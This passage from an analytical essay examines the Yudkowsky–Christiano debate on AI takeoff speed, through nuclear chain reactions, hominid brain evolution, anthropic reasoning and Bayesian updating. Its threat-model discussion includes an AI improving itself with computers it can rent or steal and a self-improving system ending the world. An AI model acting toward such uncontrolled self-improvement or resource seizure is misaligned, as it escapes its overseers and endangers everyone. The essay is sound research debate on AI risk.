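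Having the core is different from being good at many things. In 2021 OpenAI's language model GPT-3 could attempt a huge variety of text problems, and DeepMind's program MuZero could play dozens of video games better than any chimpanzee. Yudkowsky called both weirdly shallow. He argued that gradient descent lets a network memorise simple patterns from far more data than any animal sees, so the network covers wide areas without understanding them deeply and generalises poorly beyond them. He accepted that shallow systems might earn a lot of money, and said he would be only mildly surprised if AI were a big business ten years later but still lacked the core.

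This makes the idea hard to test, and Yudkowsky made it harder by declining to explain the mechanism in full. He told Ngo that he had specific ideas about how to build general AI, but he thought that publishing them would do the world a disservice if they were right, and that an argument based on them would be unsound if they were wrong. Others can judge the core only by the effects he predicts for it.

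Ngo tried to get such a prediction. He reasoned that people of low intelligence have the core, that chimpanzees do not, and that AI without the core would soon do some scientific work better than the least able people. He thought it would then be strange if this AI fell short of Einstein, since the least able person and Einstein have nearly the same kind of brain and the gap between them is narrow. Yudkowsky replied that he expected AI without the core to fall short of even the least able people. He now thought the human range was somewhat wider than he had believed, because DeepMind's Go programs took a couple of years to get from professional level to beating everyone. But he still thought it would be "quite weird" to spend a long time with AIs that could hold humanlike conversations and run their own companies but were poor at science.

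The AI researcher Steven Byrnes later defended a similar idea in *Foom & Doom 1*, which argues that a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" remains undiscovered and offers the human brain as proof that it exists. The evolutionary evidence supports only part of this. If few genes separate us from our common ancestor with chimpanzees, then the final addition was small, but it was added to an ape brain that Yudkowsky calls insanely complicated, so the resulting human brain could be far from simple. Yudkowsky avoided this problem by expecting AI to reach generality with a much less complicated design than a chimpanzee's.

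### The nuclear pile

Christiano's essay says that before there is AI that is great at improving itself, there will be AI that is mediocre at it. Yudkowsky answered with the physics of a chain reaction. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms and release more. The multiplication factor *k* is the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in this one. Yudkowsky contrasted a *k* of 0.999 with a *k* of 1.001. Starting with 1,000 neutrons and adding none from outside, the two cases develop like this:

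| Generations | Neutrons if *k* = 0.999 | Neutrons if *k* = 1.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 905 | 1,105 |
| 1,000 | 368 | 2,717 |
| 10,000 | fewer than 1 | about 22 million |

A 0.2% difference in the design determines whether a chain reaction dies out or keeps growing until something stops it. If self-improvement works like this, an AI just below the threshold gains a little from each round of changes and then stalls, while one just above it keeps improving.

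The 2013 paper describes the history behind the comparison. On 2 December 1942, in a rackets court at the University of Chicago, the physicist Enrico Fermi and his team pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite in stages. After each pull, the neutron count rose and levelled off. Fermi then ordered one more pull of twelve inches and predicted that this time the count would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes for twenty-eight minutes, a roughly 16,000-fold increase, before the team shut the pile down.

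The value of *k* that day was only 1.0006, and growth was slow because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons come out with a delay, and without them the pile would have been below the threshold. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same *k*, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times faster. Growth past a threshold can therefore still be slow if each round takes a long time. In the 2013 paper, Yudkowsky's hard takeoff needs an AI that can improve itself with better software, or with computers it can rent or steal, because waiting for new chip factories would slow each round.

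A pile also gives some warning. Below the threshold, a steady outside source of neutrons produces a steady count 1/(1 − *k*) times the size of the source, which is 10 times at a *k* of 0.9, 100 times at 0.99 and 1,000 times at 0.999. Fermi had a theory for interpreting such readings, and he had calculated in advance that the pile would become critical between the 56th and 57th layers. Yudkowsky worries that nobody has a comparable theory of minds.

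In a footnote to the paper, Yudkowsky says he intends no argument by analogy, since uranium atoms are not intelligent. In 2021 he used the pile only to show that smooth changes in a cause can produce an abrupt change in the effect. The example does show this, but it cannot establish that AI has such a threshold or that developers will cross it quickly. Christiano asked why AI would overtake human researchers only when it could double its ability in ten seconds, instead of earlier, when it doubled in a year. He compared this to predicting that cultural evolution would be infinitely fast, and thought the obvious prediction was that it would overtake biological evolution as soon as it became equally fast. Yudkowsky asked when in hominid history the two had been equally fast, and denied that anyone could measure such a rate for AI. He later summed up his decisive system as the first to scale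 with computing power, to acquire the real core of generality, or to pass a multiplication factor of 1. Christiano called these models "bonkers" and said he would love to bet against them.

### What growing brains show about returns

In the 2013 paper, Yudkowsky asks how much extra ability a mind gains from a given improvement in its design or increase in its computing power, and whether it can use that gain to improve itself. He does not simply compare what humans have achieved beyond chimpanzees with our extra brain tissue. He puts human brains at about four times the size of chimpanzee brains (the skull measurements give 3.3), but says this ratio reveals little by itself because he thinks most of the difference between the species lies in better algorithms.

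Yudkowsky considers a mutation that lets a human brain do the same work with 19 per cent of the body's energy instead of 20. If its owner already thinks well enough to outwit the deer it hunts, and further thinking would bring little benefit, the brain should shrink and the body should use the saved energy elsewhere. Hominid brains grew instead, so the benefit of extra thinking must have outweighed the energy it used. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox, in which making a resource more efficient raises the total amount that people spend on it. Yudkowsky infers that bigger brains made hominids noticeably better at thinking, and that better thinking led to more descendants.

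Brains could also have grown without any improvement in their algorithms. If food became easier to get, or if living with tools and clever companions made thought more valuable, a larger brain would be a net advantage even with the same algorithms. Larger brains would still bring real benefits in that case, so the inference most important to Yudkowsky's argument would hold, but his claim about algorithms would not follow.

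He also uses the timing of the fossils. If each improvement to a brain were much harder to find than the last, the later stages should have taken far longer than the earlier ones. On his figures, *Australopithecus* took about 3.2 million years to become *Homo erectus*, which took about 1.8 million to become *Homo sapiens*. He admits that three named fossils prove little, so he adds an argument from population genetics. A mutation with a fitness advantage of *s* has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading through a whole population of size *N*, and takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to do so. With an advantage of 3 per cent and half a million individuals, the chance is 6 per cent and the time is 875 generations. If the advantage falls to 0.03 per cent, the chance is 0.06 per cent and the time is about 87,500 generations, or over two million years for a species like ours. Evolution would have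 almost stopped if each improvement had brought so little, and it did not.

Yudkowsky acknowledges complications. Selection probably concentrated more and more on brains as hominids came to depend on them, so steady returns on increasing selection pressure could look like accelerating returns. If hominids also chose the cleverest mates, a tiny advantage in intelligence could have led to disproportionately more offspring. He concludes only that the returns were not falling steeply.

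His last piece of evidence is that only one species came to dominate through intelligence, whereas none of the millions of poisonous species has monopolised poison. If each gain in intelligence had been much harder to achieve than the previous one, he argues, chimpanzees should have been catching up with us. The fossil record weakens this point because other hominid lineages, such as the Neanderthals, also evolved large brains and then died out. Their extinction makes the gap between humans and their nearest living relatives look wider than the one that evolution produced.

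In 2021 Yudkowsky described this kind of reasoning as using a historical observation to put a lower bound on a curve relating input to output. This is a weaker claim than the analogy that AI will develop as hominids did, which critics could answer by listing differences between the two. Mutation and selection, which have no foresight, produced a certain amount of intelligence with a certain amount of effort, so engineers who can plan ahead should get at least as much from the same effort. For instance, evolution has hardly ever produced a freely rotating wheel because half-built versions are useless, but people can design one on paper.

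Critics can still object that engineers might find the first stages far easier than evolution did and the last stage only slightly easier. The paper considers a world in which it takes eighty years to build an AI equal to *Homo erectus* and another ninety to reach *Homo sapiens*. Yudkowsky would find that astonishing, because natural selection took hundreds of millions of years to produce *erectus* and less than two million more to produce *sapiens*. He compares human intelligence to the icing on a chimpanzee cake, and says that someone who can bake the cake should manage the icing. But this assumes that AI developers are building the same kind of intelligence. A footnote concedes that they might match *Homo erectus* on most tasks by different methods, as chess programs match people, and then struggle to go further.

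Even a secure bound would not establish a jump. Let *E* be the total effort spent on improving a mind and *I* its ability, and suppose that *I* is proportional to *E*, a steady return like the one the paper finds in the fossils. Evolution's effort does not depend on how clever the animals are, so ability rises in a straight line. A mind that improves itself supplies effort in proportion to its ability, so *E* grows at a rate proportional to *E*, which is exponential growth. If ability rises faster than effort, say as the square of *E*, it becomes infinite in the equation after a finite time. If it rises only as the logarithm of *E*, progress keeps slowing. These results come from feedback on a smooth curve and do not require a small design change to produce a sudden jump in ability. The paper and the 2021 comments give separate arguments for fast takeoff, and evidence for one is not automatically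 evidence for the other.

### A single case, viewed by its own product

Yudkowsky's argument relies on one event. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* makes this objection to a related argument of his, that humans control the future of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent. It calls for more than "a sample size of 1" and considers other animals that live together, such as chimpanzees and leopards. Chimpanzees have no such control over the leopards. One case can refute a rule about precursors, but it can't show how often small changes produce large jumps.

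Human evolution may also be a biased case. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) contrasts two hypotheses. In one, evolution can improve nervous systems step by step up to the human level, and intelligence arises on most planets that have life. In the other, workable designs are so rare that intelligence arises on one such planet in 10^1000. Under either hypothesis, every civilisation finds that intelligence arose on its own planet, so we can't simply infer from our existence which is true.

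Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this. Under the self-indication assumption, you should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist, which directly supports the view that intelligence evolves easily. Shulman and Bostrom warn that some people will object to reaching that conclusion with almost no evidence. Under the rival self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were randomly chosen from the observers who do exist. This doesn't directly support the same view, and it makes the details of Earth's history important. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the objection either fails or is weakened, depending on which approach is right, and that other difficulties remain.

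Yudkowsky's argument about apes and humans depends mostly on timing. He compares evolution to lockpickers who have five hours to open five locks, each of which normally takes much longer than that. The few who succeed will have opened the locks at scattered times, and the hardest lock will have taken them about as long as the others. Hard steps in evolution, meaning those that almost never happen, should likewise be widely spaced on the planets where they did happen. If five hard steps are scattered at random over five billion years, the chance that a particular one took six million years or less is about 0.6 per cent, so the change from ape to human is unlikely to have been a hard step. For the roughly fifty million years since our ancestors were like mice, the same calculation gives about 5 per cent, and Yudkowsky calls a hard step in that period improbable but not quite impossible.

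Shulman and Bostrom's figures also suggest that the last stage took relatively little trial and error. They estimate that all animals alive at one time together have about 10^25 neurons, and that nervous systems have existed for less than a billion years. At any one time before farming, all living humans together had fewer than 10^18 neurons. If we multiply neurons by years as a rough measure of trial and error, the human line since the split accounts for less than a billionth of the total.

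The objection has a subtler form that timing does not address. In slides on the same subject, Shulman notes that octopuses, crows and elephants all evolved considerable intelligence from something like a flatworm. Human intelligence may evolve easily too, or going beyond the crow or the chimpanzee may be a hard step. But he adds that the flatworm's nervous system may have been unusually easy to extend, and that we observe this because other ancestors would have left no observers. In that case, small changes bring large gains only in a rare kind of brain, and we could infer little from step 5 about designs that AI developers happen upon. A general mind would still exist, and chimpanzees would still fall far short of it in impact. Researchers can directly examine whether artificial networks are easy to extend, as they do with scaling laws.

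### Ninety-five per cent of what?

No agreed measure supports Yudkowsky's figure for shared brain technology. Anatomy, neuron counts and DNA would each give a different figure. He once described a precursor with nineteen out of twenty critical insights, but nobody has a list of the insights in a brain. The same problem arises in AI. Yudkowsky said that if matrix multiplication and specialised chips count as part of the technology, AlphaGo added very little to what came before, yet it broke the trend in Go.

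Any high percentage is enough to refute the rule about precursors, but the vagueness of the figure matters more for Christiano's actual claim. Yudkowsky asked whether he was ruling out a world-ending prototype with no earlier, profitable version containing 90 per cent of its technology. Christiano said he had no strong view about that. He did expect that whatever the decisive system does, earlier systems will have done practically the same thing, only less well. Chimpanzees do not do practically the same thing as humans, so they do not test this claim. Human ancestors with brains like ours are a better test. Before farming, there were fewer than ten million people. They had essentially modern brains, and so all of the brain technology, but less than 10 per cent of humanity's present impact. This is even stronger evidence that impact does not follow from technology, but it makes it harder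 to attribute the final leap to a change in the brain.

### The argument in 2025

In 2025, Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, who moderated the talks with Ngo, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In its online supplement, *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* summarizes the comparison: "If it can happen with humans, it can probably happen with AIs too."

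The supplement claims less about the cause of the human jump than Yudkowsky did in 2021. It says that nobody knows exactly what took humans past the threshold to general intelligence, so nobody knows how close AI is to a threshold of its own or what the approach would look like. Progress in mathematics and chess has not brought AI to general intelligence. A model three or four times larger, as human brains are compared with chimpanzee brains, might be enough, or it might take an entirely different architecture and another decade. Yudkowsky had doubted in 2021 that size explained the human case, but the supplement treats size alone as a possibility and considers the danger serious either way.

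Leaving the cause open protects the argument from much of the dispute about brains, but it makes the word "probably" harder to justify. The human jump is a guide to AI only if whatever caused it is also present when companies train and select their systems.

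## Christiano's reply that evolution was not aiming at intelligence

Christiano thinks AI development lacks what caused the jump from chimpanzees to humans. His 2018 essay grants much of what Yudkowsky says about apes, including that some simple change to a chimpanzee might make it far better at technology. He finds this unsurprising because evolution had never been selecting chimpanzees for technology. On his account, chimpanzees are nearly useless because nothing optimised them to be useful, not because evolution had been working towards a useful animal and succeeded only with humans.

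If Christiano is right, the jump from chimpanzees to humans shows what happens when a process starts to select for an ability it had not selected for before. AI developers have wanted useful systems from the start, so their systems should become useful gradually.

### What evolution rewarded in chimpanzees

In the passage that *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes from the essay, Christiano says that humans get their advantage from making and using technology, doing science and accumulating culture, and that the task a chimpanzee faces is largely independent of these abilities. He thinks evolution eventually produced humans only because the two overlap slightly. With so little overlap, evolution could leave large and easy improvements to these abilities unmade in apes for a very long time.

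Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hundred mutations are available to an ape, each affecting both its foraging and its toolmaking. Selection has been working on foraging for millions of years, so any mutation that improved it by more than 1 per cent has already spread. Toolmaking never mattered, so a few of the hundred might still improve it by 20 per cent each. Five of those would make the ape about two and a half times as good at making tools, while its foraging would barely change.

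The traits that natural selection favors can also change quickly. When an animal moves to a new habitat or picks up a new habit, a skill that gave it almost no advantage may become very useful. The population genetics in Yudkowsky's 2013 paper implies that if new surroundings increase a skill's advantage a hundredfold, a change that would have taken more than two million years takes about 22,000.

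Christiano says that nothing analogous will happen to AI projects. He adds that something similar often happens while gradient descent is training a network, but he does not see it at the level of the whole machine-learning community. In 2021 Yudkowsky raised the case of an AI system that starts working only after somebody tells its makers about batch normalisation, a technique for making training more stable. Christiano answered that this happens to individual projects all the time, but he didn't expect it at the state of the art, where people have already taken the easy gains.

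Christiano has two answers to the possible objection that evolution always selects for fitness and humans, at eight billion, are very fit, so it was selecting for human intelligence all along. First, evolution can't anticipate which skills will matter most to an animal's great-grandchildren. Second, it acts on individuals, while intelligence mostly benefits groups. He says individuals barely benefit from passing their knowledge on to the next generation.

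If a forager teaches twenty unrelated companions a better way to fish, each of them might raise 2 per cent more children, while the teacher, having spent time teaching, raises 1 per cent fewer. The band gains forty times what the teacher loses, but the genetic variant that inclined the forager to teach becomes rarer, because everybody else in the band now does better than its carrier. These numbers are also invented, and the result depends on the pupils being unrelated to the teacher. Parents who teach their own children help copies of their own genes, so Christiano's "barely" is too strong for families. The effect weakens selection for culture but does not remove it.

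The fossils fit some parts of this account better than others. Hominid brains grew for much of the last two million years, which is hard to explain unless evolution was selecting for something that bigger brains did well. Nearly all of the increase in human power over the world came in the last 10,000 years, when brains were no longer growing. So whatever evolution was selecting for changed gradually, while human power, which Yudkowsky points to, changed abruptly, as Christiano would predict. But if hominids used their energy-intensive brains mainly for thinking, evolution was selecting for intelligence throughout that growth, though it may not have been doing so in chimpanzees. Christiano can still say that it selected for the kind of thinking that helps a hunter raise more children, which differs from the kind that science requires.

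### Smooth on the target, abrupt elsewhere

Christiano draws from the example the general principle that evolution changes continuously on the narrow measure it optimises but can change extremely rapidly on others. He says the same of human technology, where features that nobody is optimising change rapidly all the time. Since AI developers will optimise for usefulness, he concludes that progress in usefulness is "much more likely to be linear". He uses "linear" loosely to mean without a jump, since elsewhere in the essay he expects growth to keep accelerating.

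Christiano's reason for the principle, which he gave in the conversation with Yudkowsky, was that things are easier to improve when people haven't spent much money on them. If many competitors are already spending heavily to improve something, they will have found most of the large, cheap gains. This also gave him a rough test for a jump. He is surprised when research yields a product worth far more than the research cost. A tenfold return wouldn't surprise him in a case picked because it worked.

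The cane toad is a good test of half of the principle. In 1935 Queensland released this poisonous species from the Americas to eat the beetles that were damaging its sugar cane. The toads did little about the beetles but spread across northern Australia, where predators had no experience of their poison. Evolution had not selected the toads for life in Australia, and their biology did not change on the voyage. Measured by success in Australia, they went from nothing to a plague within a few decades.

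In a footnote to his post, Ngo considers invasive species and runaway sexual selection as possible examples of evolution leaping forward. In runaway sexual selection, females come to prefer some ornament, such as a long tail, and their offspring inherit both the ornament and the preference, so each drives the other further. Ngo decides that both cases are better described as a change in the objective than as a species quickly getting fitter in a given environment. This supports the part of Christiano's argument about shifting targets, because it means a species can succeed abruptly when the objective changes, without having any special property itself.

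These cases don't test the other half of the claim, that progress is smooth on the measure being optimised. That test requires something people were already trying hard to improve, and the atomic bomb is the best-known counterexample. In a short summary of his essay, Christiano called nuclear weapons the biggest exception to the historical record he relies on. In his conversation with Yudkowsky, Shulman cites data from the research group AI Impacts on sudden jumps in technological trends, and agrees that nuclear weapons are an extreme case. He adds that the country with the most money to spend built them, and that the big gains in military power per dollar came later, with the hydrogen bomb and over the following decade.

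Shulman's point partly saves the principle, because a general cares about the price of destruction as well as the size of each explosion. But if explosive power per bomb jumps and explosive power per dollar doesn't, the principle's defenders can decide afterwards that power per dollar was the measure that mattered. The principle makes a prediction only if somebody names the measure in advance. Christiano did propose some measures for AI, including the revenue or quality that a fixed investment buys in a given domain, and the amount of computing needed for a fixed task.

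Yudkowsky used E-gold, an early digital currency, as an example of a case where usefulness does not rise smoothly. By 2021, he said, E-gold was already illegal. A version that was 10 per cent better would have been worth nothing, so an inventor who wanted to make money from a clever idea had to come up with Bitcoin. He thinks that much of the economy rejects small improvements in this way and rewards only those large enough to get round the rules. If so, people who optimise for usefulness may see no return until they are close to a threshold and a huge return beyond it. Christiano replied that Bitcoin is small even compared with the AI of the day, and listed things that AI could improve without breaking any rules, including factories, solar panels, robots and mining equipment. Shulman went through American output industry by industry and found trillions of dollars' worth in which regulators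 would not stand in the way, such as manufacturing, warehouses and software. In those industries, at least, a slightly better AI system can earn slightly more money.

### Yudkowsky's replies

Yudkowsky answered the argument on 14 September, while reading the essay. He first objected that it was an argument from ignorance. In his paraphrase, a jump happened when evolution was doing one thing, and AI developers will be doing another, so the result might be different, and since smoothness is the default, the result will be smooth. He would have respected an argument in which Christiano explained how particular curves of investment and output produced the leap in humans, then rearranged the same curves to show what they imply for people building AI. He conceded that this might sound like an unfair demand for rigour, but said he had tried to make that kind of argument in 2013. He also asked what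 readers would make of an opposite essay that assumed a fast takeoff throughout and painstakingly showed how each argument for a slow one might fail.

Yudkowsky's criticism of how Christiano wrote the essay is fair, but it doesn't apply to Christiano's whole position. Christiano and Shulman treat smoothness as the default because people who have looked for big jumps in the performance of technologies have found few. Yudkowsky is right that the essay leaves this reason mostly implicit, and that explaining away one piece of evidence for jumps doesn't support smoothness. If the human case isn't evidence either way, Yudkowsky and Christiano are left with their earlier beliefs, which differed.

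Yudkowsky next replied that, whatever evolution was selecting for, a few added genes made an ape's brain general, so at least one small change to a mind's design can make it much more general. Christiano's own account implies that such changes exist, since he thinks simple changes to chimpanzees could make them much better at science. They disagree about whether a process that rewards generality would reach the same design abruptly.

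*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* argues that a process aiming at intelligence could well produce sudden gains too. Evolution moves in small steps, because offspring differ only slightly from their parents. If such a process produces a sudden gain, the landscape it explores must contain something like a cliff. A process that selects for intelligence directly always seeks the steepest way up, so it should run into cliffs more often than one that selects for something else. The essay also questions whether AI researchers optimise for intelligence at all, since they work with narrow proxies such as scores on particular tasks.

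A commenter on the post defended Christiano by arguing that evolution moved almost at random until something began to select for intelligence, which then increased quickly but in ordinary steps. The change could therefore have been continuous, and fast only on an evolutionary timescale. What we know is also consistent with a sudden jump, because the surviving evidence is a few skulls for every hundred thousand years, too few to distinguish a jump from fast continuous change. The commenter's account requires that intelligence could increase through small, useful steps, which the history alone cannot establish.

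In his third reply, Yudkowsky denies that there are such steps. Evolution's path to humans did not pass through species that generalised 95 per cent as well and had 10 per cent of the impact. Christiano says this is because evolution wasn't aiming at impact, whereas Yudkowsky says it is "because that's not how the underlying cognitive technology worked". He thinks Christiano is predicting a specific and unfamiliar curve, on which AI becomes general enough to double the world economy in four years but not general enough to improve itself and end the world in that time. He calls this asking for a specific miracle. He allows that some different cognitive technology might follow such a path, and that gradient descent in very large networks goes a bit further in that direction than evolution did. He is less sure that this holds for programs such as MuZero, which learns by playing games.

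Their forecasts differ most clearly on what AI will look like at the chimpanzee's stage. A week after the first conversation, Yudkowsky told Shulman that his view allows AI to reach roughly a chimpanzee's level without earning much, because chimpanzees aren't worth much, and then to improve very quickly once it can do fully general thinking. Christiano doubts there will be such a stage. In the summary of his essay, he predicted that an AI at the chimpanzee's level would look nothing like an actual chimpanzee, because its makers would have optimised it to be useful. He thought such an AI would almost certainly have given its owner a decisive advantage if it had appeared in 2018.

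### What Yudkowsky conceded

In these replies Yudkowsky partly conceded Christiano's point. He wrote that nobody had optimised humans or chimpanzees for generality, and that humans had happened to reach a part of the design space where generality led to more generality. He concluded that if people do optimise for it, "we should legit expect the curve of generality to look at least somewhat different".

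He even described one way the curve already looked different. People were trying to make general systems, and MuZero and GPT-3, though shallow, were in a sense more general than an animal at a similar stage of mental evolution, with a much simpler brain. So he accepts that the change of target matters and has a visible effect, but not that it leads to the forecast that an AI with most of a human's depth will arrive well before the decisive one.

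Yudkowsky reacted similarly to a later part of the essay, on what Christiano calls universality, the point beyond which a system could go on learning by itself to any level of ability. Christiano argues that if universality is very useful, designers will accept slower and more expensive AI to get it as early as they can. The first universal AI should therefore be weaker than a human, because evolution was under no pressure to make the same sacrifice and reached universality late, in animals that already had large and elaborate brains. Yudkowsky called this "very plausibly true" but denied that it makes the takeoff slow.

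Yudkowsky had two reasons. First, a weak universal AI would also have the abilities that gradient descent gives it. When primates began to think deeply, they could not write computer code, do exact arithmetic, or read and copy their own brains. OpenAI's Codex could already write code in 2021. Second, developers can respond to an exciting prototype by giving it a hundred times more computing power, and he saw no reason why it should then take at least five years to become dangerous. An early start at a low level delays the final stage only if progress from there is slow, and we cannot infer how fast that progress will be from Christiano's argument about targets.

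### Shah's restatement

On 22 September, Shah tried to restate the disagreement in terms that both sides would accept. He began by saying that both sides think extending past trends is the right way to get a first estimate, that deciding which trends to extend takes judgement, and that a change in whatever drives a trend can be a reason to expect a break in it.

Shah then traced the disagreement to whether a single thing drives an agent's impact on the world. He wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares think there is such a thing, which people might call general cognition or intelligence, and that it goes from absent to at or above the human level with nothing in between. On their view, rats, dogs and chimpanzees may be impressive in some ways but lack it, and it appeared between chimpanzees and humans. He wrote that Christiano thinks there is no such thing, or that it appears long before the human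 level. On Christiano's view, there are only rules of thumb that work across wider and wider ranges of problems, with correspondingly greater impact, and human evolution was unusually fast because the more general ones "weren't actually that useful" to the animals that might have evolved them. Shah thought his own opinion might be closer to Christiano's, but he wasn't sure.

Shah's last sentence about evolution states the disanalogy slightly differently. Christiano argues in his essay that evolution didn't reward the abilities that would later make humans powerful. Shah explains why: the early forms of those abilities brought little benefit to anyone. It would count against Christiano if somewhat more general thinking would have helped many animals a great deal. Evolution would then have been rewarding it all along, and its late appearance would need another explanation.

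He concluded that the two views would be hard to test against each other, because their predictions are nearly the same until Yudkowsky's driver appears. Hardly any bet between them could be settled before then.

Later that morning, Cotra pointed out that Yudkowsky now placed the important innovation well before the split between chimpanzees and humans, which made Shah's account of his view out of date. If that is Yudkowsky's position, chimpanzees already have most of whatever the driver consists of, and it is no longer clear that it goes from absent to human-level in one step. Shah's version fits the argument about takeoff better, while Cotra's fits the argument about brains. Yudkowsky seems to need an early innovation to explain the biology and a late threshold to support the forecast. Both could be true if the innovation made brains easy to extend and something else happened when they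 reached a certain size. But someone who believes in smooth scaling might also propose a size threshold, and explain it by a change in what was advantageous rather than in what the brain could do.

### The prior as a ceiling on the update

At the end of the section on chimpanzees, Christiano says that the gulf between chimpanzees and humans is very unlike the normal pattern of technological development. He finds it much simpler to explain this by supposing that evolution optimises differently from us than by inferring that intelligence is very unlike other technologies. He then claims that the prior probability of his explanation limits how much the human case can change our view of intelligence.

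The claim follows from Bayes' rule, which says how evidence should change the probability of a hypothesis. Call intelligence *jumpy* if small changes in design bring sudden, large gains even in an ability that somebody is directly selecting for. Take it as given that a technological species evolved, and let the evidence be that it arrived by a jump, with no weaker species doing a tenth as much beforehand. Suppose for simplicity that a jump is certain if intelligence is jumpy. Let *q* be the chance of seeing the jump anyway if intelligence is not jumpy. If your prior probability that intelligence is jumpy is 30 per cent, then after learning about humans it should be

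0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7*q*).

The 30 per cent is invented, like the values of *q* below, and is not based on Christiano's own estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for someone who starts at 70 per cent.

| *q* | Evidence multiplies the odds by | From a prior of 30% | From a prior of 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 32% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 46% | 82% |
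| 0.1 | 10 | 81% | 96% |

When *q* is 0.9, the human jump is nearly as likely in a smooth world as in a jumpy one, so learning about it should barely change anyone's view. When *q* is 0.1, a sceptic should become fairly confident that intelligence is jumpy. Christiano's reply therefore cancels the evidence only if *q* is close to 1, and at lower values it only weakens it. The table also shows how two people could agree about evolution and still disagree about AI. With *q* at 0.5, the sceptic thinks jumpiness is slightly less likely than not, while the believer is over 80 per cent sure of it.

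Christiano's ceiling comes from the minimum his story sets for *q*, the probability of the jump if intelligence isn't jumpy. Suppose his story about evolution's target has an 80 per cent chance of being true if intelligence isn't jumpy. If the story guarantees a jump, *q* is at least 0.8, so the evidence can multiply the odds that intelligence is jumpy by at most 1.25, and someone who starts at 30 per cent should go no higher than 35. But if evolution's indifference to technology would have produced a jump this large only half the time, the story by itself makes *q* at least 0.4. The ceiling then rises to 2.5, and 30 per cent can become 52.

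The simplification about jumpy intelligence also affects the result. If a jumpy kind of intelligence would have produced the observed pattern only 60 per cent of the time, because hominids might have crossed the threshold in some messier way, then a *q* of 0.5 raises 30 per cent to only 34. The size of the update depends on the ratio of the two chances. The title of Pope's essay, *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, amounts to a claim that this ratio is 1. Pope wrote later, and against a related inference, that training will build something inside an AI that gains abilities much faster than training could add them, as evolution did with human minds. A claim of no evidence at all is strong, since it requires the human jump to have been just as likely in a smooth world as in a jumpy one.

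Yudkowsky replied to Christiano that theories which make specific claims about reality, and which excuse away the few contradictory data points we have, often don't have very high prior probabilities. This is a real difficulty, because Christiano already knew about the human jump when he came up with a story to explain it, and it's hard to say how likely he would have thought the story beforehand. But most of the story doesn't depend on the jump, since biologists had independent reasons to believe that evolution has no foresight and that selection acts mainly on individuals. It is uncertain whether these facts should have led to a jump of this size.

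### How likely was the jump in a smooth world?

Several points made by Christiano and his allies support a high *q*. One is Shulman's estimate that other animals gain four to ten times less from being clever than people do. Shulman also noted that weak selection for intelligence lets harmful mutations build up, so an animal may think worse than its brain would allow. If its circumstances then change and cleverness becomes more useful, evolution can make quick progress just by removing those mutations.

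Another reason is the speed of culture. Christiano thinks that cultural evolution overtook biological evolution when the two were about equally fast, which Yudkowsky disputes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that culture first doubled what hominids could do in a million years, about as fast as biology did, and that each later doubling took half as long as the one before. The first ten doublings would take nearly two million years, and the next ten would take less than two thousand. A smooth process would then have increased human abilities a thousandfold in very little evolutionary time, and somebody comparing living species would see only the result.

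Yudkowsky's best evidence for a low *q* is the lack of living species close to humans in intelligence. In a smooth world, he suggested, evolution might have slowly developed a range of intelligent species, competing to exploit a niche 5 per cent better than one another. Chimpanzees, elephants and crows are nothing like that. Fossils weaken this contrast, because several large-brained hominids lived at the same time, and Yudkowsky himself called *Homo erectus* "a slightly worse human". But these species were all close relatives, and all came after whatever first made large brains worth having in one group of African apes. If a change in circumstances was enough to start the process, it is odd that no other branch of the animal kingdom met with one in hundreds of millions of years.

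Some of what he says does not affect *q*. His third reply, that the path contained no weaker general species because of how minds work, restates the claim that intelligence is jumpy. Anyone convinced by it should start with a higher prior on jumpiness, but should not count it again when estimating how often a smooth world would look like ours. The safest of the four conclusions in his argument, that a general mind is possible and lies close to an ape's, holds for every value of *q*.

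A value near 0.9 looks hard to defend when so much depends on one lineage, and a value near 0.1 doesn't account for the solid reasons why evolution might not have selected for science and technology. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about whether a chimpanzee slightly better at copying and teaching would have had more surviving offspring. If so, evolution was selecting for culture after all, and the lack of any halfway species is evidence for Yudkowsky's view. If not, Christiano's story explains the gap.

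## Language and culture as the cause of the human jump

Better copying and teaching may explain most of the human jump. On this view, people pulled ahead of the other apes because they began to keep and add to what earlier generations had worked out, which researchers call cumulative culture, and not because individuals became far better thinkers. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* describes cumulative culture as a group building new skills on top of old ones, until the results are beyond what any single person could invent. Many animals have culture in the weaker sense that they pick up habits from each other, without the habits necessarily improving over generations.

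Ngo told Yudkowsky that he had found the argument from human evolution fairly compelling until he looked into the details. He then came to think that part of the jump came from a sharp cultural shift that AI training would not repeat. If he is right, a small change to the brain gave our ancestors access to a growing store of knowledge, and that knowledge accounts for much of the jump that Yudkowsky credits to the brain's design.

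### Modern brains, late results

The oldest skulls usually assigned to *Homo sapiens* are about 300,000 years old and held brains about as large as ours. Farming began roughly 11,000 years ago, writing 5,000 years ago and modern experimental science 400 years ago. More than 96 per cent of our species' history had passed before farming began. Somebody comparing species 100,000 years ago would have seen that humans hunted unusually well and used fire, but would have had little reason to expect cities.

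Farming also began independently in several parts of the world, including the Americas, whose people had by then been separated from Eurasians for thousands of years. A recent gene variant in one population cannot explain this. The first farmers in Mexico and the Middle East must have inherited the necessary abilities from shared ancestors who had never farmed. Accumulated knowledge, denser populations and the warmer climate after the last ice age are more likely causes.

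Neither the brain nor culture alone was enough to produce humanity's impact. Researchers have raised chimpanzees in human homes, surrounded by human speech and tools, and none learned to hold a conversation. Whatever changed in the human brain was necessary for using culture, even if it did little by itself.

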